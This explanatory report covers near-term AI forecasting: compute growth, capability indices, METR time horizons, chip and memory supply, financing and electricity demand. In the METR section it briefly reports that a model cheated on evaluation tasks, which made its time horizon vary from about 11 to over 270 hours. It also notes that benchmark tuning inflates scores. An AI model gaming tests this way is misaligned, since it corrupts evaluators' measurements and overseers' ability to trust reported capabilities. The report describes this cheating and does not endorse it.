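# What drives near-term AI progress: data centres, electricity, algorithms and automated AI research in timeline forecasts

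## What drives AI progress, and how is it measured?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what the most capable AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Most forecasts for the near term, here late 2026 to about 2030, depend on three inputs: how much computing capacity companies build, whether they can get the electricity to run it, and how fast researchers improve the algorithms that turn computation into capable systems. Forecasters disagree about a fourth, the automation of AI research. AI systems already do part of this work, and if they come to do much more of it, algorithms may improve faster than past trends suggest.

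### From power plant to trained model

Today's AI models are very large collections of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, through a huge amount of multiplication and addition, to improve the model's outputs by some measure. Specialised chips do the arithmetic. Data centres house, power and cool the chips, using electricity from the grid or on-site generators.

For a sense of scale, Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, puts the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, $35 billion in capital costs and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That works out at about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per "H100-equivalent", the unit in which analysts add up chips of different types. (It is no longer the largest site: Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives that place to SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.)

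A laboratory has to divide its computing capacity among three uses. Some goes to the final training run of a model it plans to release. Some is experiment compute, used for the mostly much smaller runs in which researchers try out ideas. The rest is inference compute, which runs existing models for customers and the laboratory's own staff. The largest training run in Epoch's summary, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the number format common in training. If a site the size of New Carlisle kept its chips 40% busy, which is a plausible assumption, it could repeat that run in about three weeks.

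### Effective compute

Training compute, *T*, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so *A* doubles when the same result needs half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and illustrates it with the level of text prediction that OpenAI's GPT-2 reached in 2019. Better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match that level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year on average.

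Effective compute is the product of the two:

$$E = T \times A$$

Because *E* is a product, the growth rates of its factors multiply. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Suppose efficiency grows 3x a year. (This is a round number for the example; estimates differ widely, and a later section compares them.) Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year, which means it doubles about every three months and grows 225-fold in two years. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add, and with these numbers training compute accounts for about 59% of the growth and algorithms for 41%.

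The formula is too simple in two ways. An algorithmic improvement may help a lot in a huge training run but little in a small one, or may help with mathematics but not with prose. In either case, no single value of *A* is correct. *E* also leaves out inference compute, although the "reasoning" models that appeared in September 2024 get much of their ability from working through a problem at length before they answer.

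### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. To measure what the model can do, forecasters mostly use two measures. The broader one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they all score near 100%. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the ECI gets around this by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale, using models tested on several of them to link the benchmarks.

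The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores climb around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for instance, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all three parameters together from the scores alone. It feeds in nothing about release dates or compute, so a trend over time is a finding and not something the method puts there.

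The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores everything else relative to them. One number can summarise so many tests fairly well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject areas.

According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning step. Training compute grew roughly 5x a year throughout, so faster growth in *T* does not seem to explain the change. Under the definitions above, most of it must count as better algorithms or more inference compute.

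In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By late November the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, and Epoch's two leading models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because on 4 November Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives each score a better-founded margin of error. Older models' scores changed too, with GPT-5.2 going from 153 to 155 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 150 to 152, although neither was retrained. A safer comparison starts from GPT-5, which is fixed at 150 under both methods. From its release in August 2025 to late November 2026, the best score rose 23 points, or about 18 a year. That is faster than 14 a year, but it rests on two endpoints, and in September the leading models' scores had margins of error of about three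 points either way.

Internal data from Anthropic also suggest a faster pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the data, which covered unreleased models, from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's models had climbed the benchmark index it uses 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. Public scores may therefore lag behind what the laboratories have.

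The ECI has weaknesses that matter for forecasting. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this inflates some scores. The index also becomes less precise as models approach the maximum score on the hardest tests. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. High scores also do not guarantee good performance on real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

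### METR's time horizon

METR's yardstick has more natural units. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed (a geometric mean). It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the model's horizon, the fitted chance of success has the form

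$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

so that it equals one half when *t* = *h*, and a larger $\beta$ means a sharper drop on longer tasks.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR put GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the project, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code.

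The horizon has been doubling about every four months, but its current level is much harder to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. They are unreliable because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes. In June, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made its horizon even harder to measure. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these figures.

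On 20 November, METR published results from a broader set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but judgment lags. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. For the older kind of task, which is well specified and automatically checkable, about all one can safely say is that the time horizon of frontier models is "more than 16 hours".

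Forecasts can rely fairly well on the trend's doubling time for such tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that shift would move a forecast date by only about five months.

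Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal multiples on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google that horizons there are far shorter than on benchmarks. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. If he is right, the benchmark trend overstates both the level and the growth of the horizons that matter most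 for automating research.

The ECI and METR's time horizon show similar rates of progress. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI noticed that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures draw mainly on tasks with answers that can be checked.

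### Why automated research is a different kind of factor

In the earlier example, effective compute grows 15x a year. If a laboratory gets a one-off doubling of its training compute beyond what it had planned, its effective compute also doubles. That is worth about three months of progress, after which growth continues at the old rate from a higher level. Keeping training compute growing 5x a year requires continually building more computing capacity.

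Now suppose that AI tools make algorithmic research go 1.5 times as fast. Efficiency then grows 3<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 5.2x, a year instead of 3x, and effective compute grows about 26x. The lead over the old path widens every month for as long as the speed-up lasts. The speed-up may also grow, because more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which may help researchers find new efficiencies even faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

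The two kinds of factor overlap a little. New data centres also supply experiment compute and inference compute, which help researchers find better algorithms, and revenue from more capable AI pays for more data centres. Such a feedback loop does not necessarily sustain itself. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, the feedback can raise the growth rate for a while and then fade. Past trends already include whatever help AI gave researchers at the time, so the dispute in forecasting is about how much that help will grow.

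### Naming the milestone

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the milestone it refers to. One common milestone is the "automated coder" defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Cunningham and colleagues define a more demanding milestone, at which AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ human researchers at that point, because of regulation or slowness to change. A further milestone is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. Good algorithms for writing code might produce an automated coder within a couple of years without making self-sustaining acceleration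 achievable.

Forecasts of benchmark milestones need the same care. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of a working month (about 167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, which is 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 20 if it doubles every six. At that point, AI would have a 50% success rate on tidy software tasks of that length. Naam's evidence suggests that AI will take longer to be able to do a month of someone's actual research job, which has partly stated goals and results that nobody can check quickly.

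## How fast is AI computing capacity growing, and can chips and money keep it growing?

Published growth rates for AI computing capacity range from about 2.5x to 4.6x a year, mostly because they measure different things. Some are for the total stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Others are for the chips sold each quarter, the largest single data centre, or the capacity that the leading laboratories use. The laboratories' capacity can grow faster than the total stock for a few years, but not indefinitely.

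### Stock, additions and the largest site

Additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026. In 2023 the rate was roughly 6x, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could also explain it. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

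One early sign of a pickup comes from a single quarter of shipments by one supplier. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs (the AI chips Google designs for itself) in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are also more powerful, so Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of these shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Growth in the total stock of AI chips follows growth in yearly sales with a delay. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. About 13 million of those were sold in 2025. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5x a year, manufacturers will sell about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would then grow 2.7x to 53 million in 2026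 and 2.6x to 137 million in 2027, with the growth rate gradually approaching 2.5x. An older Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, is higher at least partly because it includes the rush of 2023.

Not all the chips sold are running yet. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

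The largest AI data centre has grown faster than total AI computing capacity. In August 2024 the record was 80,000 H100-equivalents, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. By May 2026 it was 760,000, at Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI's fitted trend for these records doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3x a year. When Epoch compiled the list in June, it expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July and hold the record until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site is due to reach 2 million. Cedar Rapids should then reach 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. If every site opens on time, the record will have doubled about every eight months from May 2026 to January 2028. But most of that growth would arrive in the last four months, so a modest construction delay would temporarily make the trend appear to have ended.

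A larger data centre makes it easier to train one very large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. But the size of the largest data centre is a poor guide to the world's total computing capacity. Even Colossus 2 holds only a few per cent of the world's AI chips, so the largest site can grow faster than the world total for years if companies concentrate their chips in fewer places.

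The highest published growth rate is for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for this work grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for plain computing capacity. Much of the difference probably comes from memory. A model reads its input in one parallel pass, at a speed limited by the chip's arithmetic. It then writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the text so far from memory. In long agent sessions that record is large, so fetching takes more time than calculating. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the memory bandwidth of the world's chips (how much data they can fetch per second) has been growing 4.1x a year, compared with 3.4x for their arithmetic. A forecaster who applies 2.5x to everything will therefore underestimate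 how many agents companies can run.

### How the leading laboratories outgrow the industry

Progress at the frontier depends on what the leading laboratories can use, and they use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
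| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for about 3.5 million chips. That is 22% of the world's working chips if installation takes three months and 30% if it takes six, hence Epoch's range of 20–30%. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are less certain, because their parent companies also use chips to serve cloud customers and to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

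Five "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. A laboratory can therefore expand by renting existing chips, without anyone making more. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

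The leading laboratories' computing capacity is growing faster than the industry's because their share of the world stock is rising. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of roughly 4x a year. To grow 4x in a year when the world stock triples, as it did in 2025, OpenAI has to increase its share by about a third (3 × 1.33 = 4).

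A share can't pass 100%, though. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI go from 25% of the world's compute to 75%, that gives them a single tripling on top of the industry's growth, and they can never repeat it. How long it lasts depends on the gap between the two rates:

- If the laboratories grow 4x a year and the world stock 3x, going from 25% to 75% takes 3.8 years, until late 2029.
- If the world stock grows only 2.5x, it takes 2.3 years, until spring 2028.

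In Epoch's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of total AI computing capacity. If their capacity grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x, their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches 80% within five.

The practical ceiling is likely to be lower than 75%, because rival laboratories want the same chips, and so do Meta's and Google's advertising businesses, which make a lot of money using those chips. When the laboratories reach that ceiling, their growth falls to the industry's rate. On current figures, it would drop from about 4x a year to about 2.5x, even without a shortage or crash.

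### Fabrication, packaging and memory

Sustaining even 2.5x growth depends first on making enough chips. An AI chip needs three scarce components: logic dies, which do the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data and feeds it to the dies; and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough to work at full speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each goes to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, the four largest US designers of AI chips.

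Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages chips with a process called CoWoS, which sets logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The four designers were taking nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC expanded through 2025, and their share fell to 80–85%, so the shortage eased within about a year.

Memory then became the bottleneck. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM in large quantities, and all three have effectively sold out. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest circuits. This suggests that SK Hynix can't expand quickly with its own money. A new chip plant usually takes two years or more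 to build and equip, so a plant approved in late 2026 would add little memory before 2029.

Part of the recent growth in memory supply for American chips also came from memory that had previously gone to China, a major buyer until the end of 2024. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls shut them out. In the second half of 2025, the American designers bought nearly all of the world's supply. They can't gain much more by displacing other buyers, so their memory supply can now grow only as fast as the three suppliers expand production.

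The four designers also need more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice the H200's 141. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory now makes up 63% of component costs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The supply of HBM also determines how many agents the world can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM shipped through 2027 could serve 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents based on frontier models.

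The supply of logic dies is less tight than that of packaging and HBM. TSMC makes logic dies too, on production lines that also serve phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 the four designers used about 12% of the world's most advanced logic capacity, compared with more than 90% of packaging and HBM by value. The designers can get more logic capacity by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. Epoch expects logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of its output.

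Memory has been in short supply since 2025, so the 2.5x growth rate already reflects the shortage. Manufacturing limits are therefore unlikely to make growth collapse before 2028, but the shortage also makes a return to the 6x growth of 2023 very unlikely. There is less evidence about growth after 2027, because supply will then depend on factories that companies are only now deciding whether to build.

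### Is there enough demand?

Companies will keep buying chips only if people want the output. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people might want. To estimate supply, they modelled Kimi K2.6, a capable open-weight model, running on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which make up about 40% of the world's compute. They worked out how long the chips would spend calculating and fetching data, then corrected these theoretical estimates using 111 real test runs. The correction cut the predicted output of a typical GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

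The chips' output depends heavily on how much text the model must keep in view. They could write 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000, which are more typical of long agent sessions. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, demand would be an estimated 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but possibly not if they were long.

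The growth rates are more worrying than the levels. Supply grows about 3.4x a year in their model, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about 10x a year. If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply will nearly triple every year, and even a tenfold surplus will disappear in a little over two years. But token counts are a weak proxy for demand, because they mix large models with small, cheap ones, and because people would want fewer tokens at higher prices.

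Prices and outages are consistent with the estimate. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers of Anthropic were running into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand. For now, weak demand seems unlikely to slow the buildout. But during a shortage, every chip that serves a paying user is one that a laboratory's researchers can't use for training.

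### Capital spending and cash flow

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of it goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. The four companies' combined plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third. Microsoft cut its own plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in building capacity for it, not because it lacked money.

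Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That is nearly 60% above the four companies' 2026 guidance, though the bank may be counting more companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, has already said it will raise its spending significantly.

The hyperscalers may soon be unable to cover their capital spending from what they earn. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything, was growing about 23%. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the start date of the fit moves that point by a quarter either way, and adjusting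 for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

Alphabet spent $9.07 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI*. Epoch's trend had put the point where its spending would exceed its operating cash around the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft, which on the same trend would reach that point last of the five companies, in 2028, still had $18.6 billion left over. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months had shrunk to $1.2 billion by the first quarter, from about $26 billion a year earlier, The Next Web (2026) reported.

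A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable. All five companies are, partly because they pay for chips upfront but deduct the cost from profits gradually over the chips' working life. Negative free cash flow does mean, however, that further growth depends on investors. The Decoder notes that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and in the first nine months of 2026 the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds. Investors have also become more wary. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% after its results, while Oracle's rose nearly 11% when it announced that it would limit outside financing.

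The laboratories' spending on compute is growing even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, after about $3 billion in the first quarter and a reported $6 billion in the second. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion in 2026. Over several years, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, while hyperscalers' capital spending grows only 1.7x a year. The two laboratories are therefore taking up a growing share of what the hyperscalers build.

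### Will lenders fill the gap?

Some people in the industry think money is already the main constraint. The Information, introducing a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion (Epoch's figure is $38 billion). It also cited a total cost of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Cloud companies like these three borrow heavily to build and have much weaker balance sheets than Microsoft or Google, so they would feel a shortage of capital first.

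Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues the opposite, using Anthropic as its example. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026 Epoch could trace nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan, much of which investors had arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

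In the larger part, a company created for the deal borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. It buys more than a gigawatt of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. The 2.75-point gap is an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to lenders, because the protected debt also gets repaid first. A similar arrangement raised about $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google backing the rent payments.

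This is good evidence that a laboratory can buy far more compute than its own cash would allow, but weaker evidence that the whole industry can do the same for years. Most lenders wanted a guarantee from a larger company, and the guarantors, Broadcom and Google, profit from every TPU installed. The guarantees cost Google nothing today. But if AI revenue fell short of expectations, Google would have to honour them just as its own investments were paying off badly, and its parent is already spending more cash than it takes in. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way through 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is about $760 billion, roughly 15 times the debt behind Anthropic's plan.

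So finance probably won't stop the buildout in 2027, though a bad year for AI revenue could.

### Running out of GDP

The size of the economy limits spending on AI, even if lenders are willing to fund more. The economist Basil Halperin has argued that the growth of AI compute may "run out of GDP". Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of gross world product and 3% of US GDP. Computing infrastructure alone made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

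If AI spending keeps growing 70% a year from 1% of world GDP in 2026, and the world economy grows 5% a year in nominal terms, AI's share reaches about 7% in 2030 and 11% in 2031. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more money buys about 2.2x as much new compute (1.7 × 1.3), a little below the recent 2.5x. The industry could therefore stay near its present growth rate until about 2030, but only if its spending took up a several times larger share of the economy than it does today.

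Sustaining growth of 4x a year would be much harder. The laboratories manage it now by raising their share of the total stock of AI computing capacity. Once they can no longer do that, Epoch AI calculates, 4x growth would need capital spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world economic output, and would still be rising. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

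That last condition is also the main reply to Halperin. If AI systems raise output enough, GDP grows along with the spending, and spending takes longer to reach the limit. A forecaster who relies on this assumes that AI will have a large economic effect before the compute that is supposed to produce it has arrived. A more modest reply is that compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. In the example above, the stock reaches 137 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If spending then froze and chips improved by 30% a year, the stock would still grow by about 80% in 2028 and 60% in 2029, so growth would slow but not stop suddenly.

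### How large a training run by 2030?

In 2024, before most of this spending, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which judged that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. It considered electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the delays in moving data between chips, and found electricity and chips the tightest limits. The target is 400 times Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, from July 2025. When a laboratory could reach it depends on how fast training compute grows:

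| Growth per year | Years after Grok 4 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3.7 | early 2029 |
| 4x | 4.3 | late 2029 |
| 3x | 5.5 | end of 2030 |
| 2.5x | 6.5 | start of 2032 |

The evidence from 2026 supports growth of about 4x a year for now, below the long-run trend of 5x. OpenAI's compute has grown at about 4x a year. Its spending is growing 3x a year, which buys close to 4x as much compute if chips get 30% cheaper, though the rise in rental prices in 2026 will have reduced that. Anthropic is growing faster, from a smaller base. After 2027 or 2028, 2.5x to 3x is a better assumption, because the laboratories will have much less room to increase their share of the industry's computing capacity and will depend on how much the industry as a whole can make and finance.

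If training compute grows 4x a year until the end of 2027 and 3x a year after that, a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP becomes possible in spring 2030. If growth slows to 2.5x a year instead of 3x, the date moves to autumn 2030, and if that slowdown comes at the end of 2026, it moves to spring 2031. Epoch's 2024 judgment still looks reasonable, but it leaves little room for growth to slow sooner.

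The number of chips is also plausible. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would occupy about 58 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, nearly three times as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, the world stock will pass 800 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need about 7% of it. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's working chips at the end of 2025. If it kept that share, it would have to devote more than half of its chips to a single model for those 100 days, while customers and researchers competed for the rest.

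These dates could be too late, because the largest laboratories no longer disclose their training compute and one of them may already have trained a model with much more compute than Grok 4. They could also be too early, because a laboratory that benefits more from using compute for experiments or serving customers may let its largest training run grow more slowly than its total compute.

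## Will electricity supply slow the growth?

The growth rates in the previous section assume that data centres will have enough electricity to run their chips when they arrive. People who call power the bottleneck may mean that the country won't generate enough, that a particular site won't get firm power (power available at any hour) by the date its chips arrive, or that electricity will cost too much. In late 2026, the main problem is getting firm power to particular sites. Price hardly matters to the companies building data centres. National generation looks adequate for the next year or two but could become a limit towards 2030.

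### How much electricity AI needs

Power demand grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI used this to project the power of the largest single training run in 2030, in a white paper written with EPRI, a non-profit that does research with the electricity industry. It divided the annual growth in training compute (4–5x) by the annual growth in chips' energy efficiency (26–40%) and in the length of training runs (10–20%). If compute grows 4.5x, efficiency 40% and duration 15%, power grows 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8x a year. The historical rate is 2.2x. The paper projects that the largest run will draw 4–16 GW in 2030, compared with a little over 100 MW when the paper was written.

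The upper end of that range is doubtful. Epoch did not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and limits on chips and money will probably slow the growth of training compute after 2027. If compute grows only 3x a year, the same calculation gives power growth of 1.9x a year.

A single training run uses a small part of total AI power capacity. Epoch considers it plausible that this capacity will exceed 100 GW worldwide by 2030, with more than 50 GW in the United States. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects data centres of every kind to hold 136 GW of computing equipment worldwide at the end of 2026 and 316 GW in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026).

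The newest official US projection comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory with no commercial interest in data centres. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. That is an average draw of 74 GW. They start from planned shipments of computing equipment and work out how much power each device will use. EPRI's *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026) starts from building projects instead and reaches a similar range, 9–17%. Its low scenario counts most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high scenario counts all projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning. The agreement gives some confidence in the demand estimates,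 but neither method shows whether there will be enough power to meet that demand.

Estimates of data centres' current share of US electricity demand range from 4% to about 7%. EPRI puts it at 4–5%, and BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, at 5.9%. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts it at about 7%, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*. The estimates probably differ because the organisations count different buildings. The IEA also found that data centres' electricity demand grew 17% in 2025.

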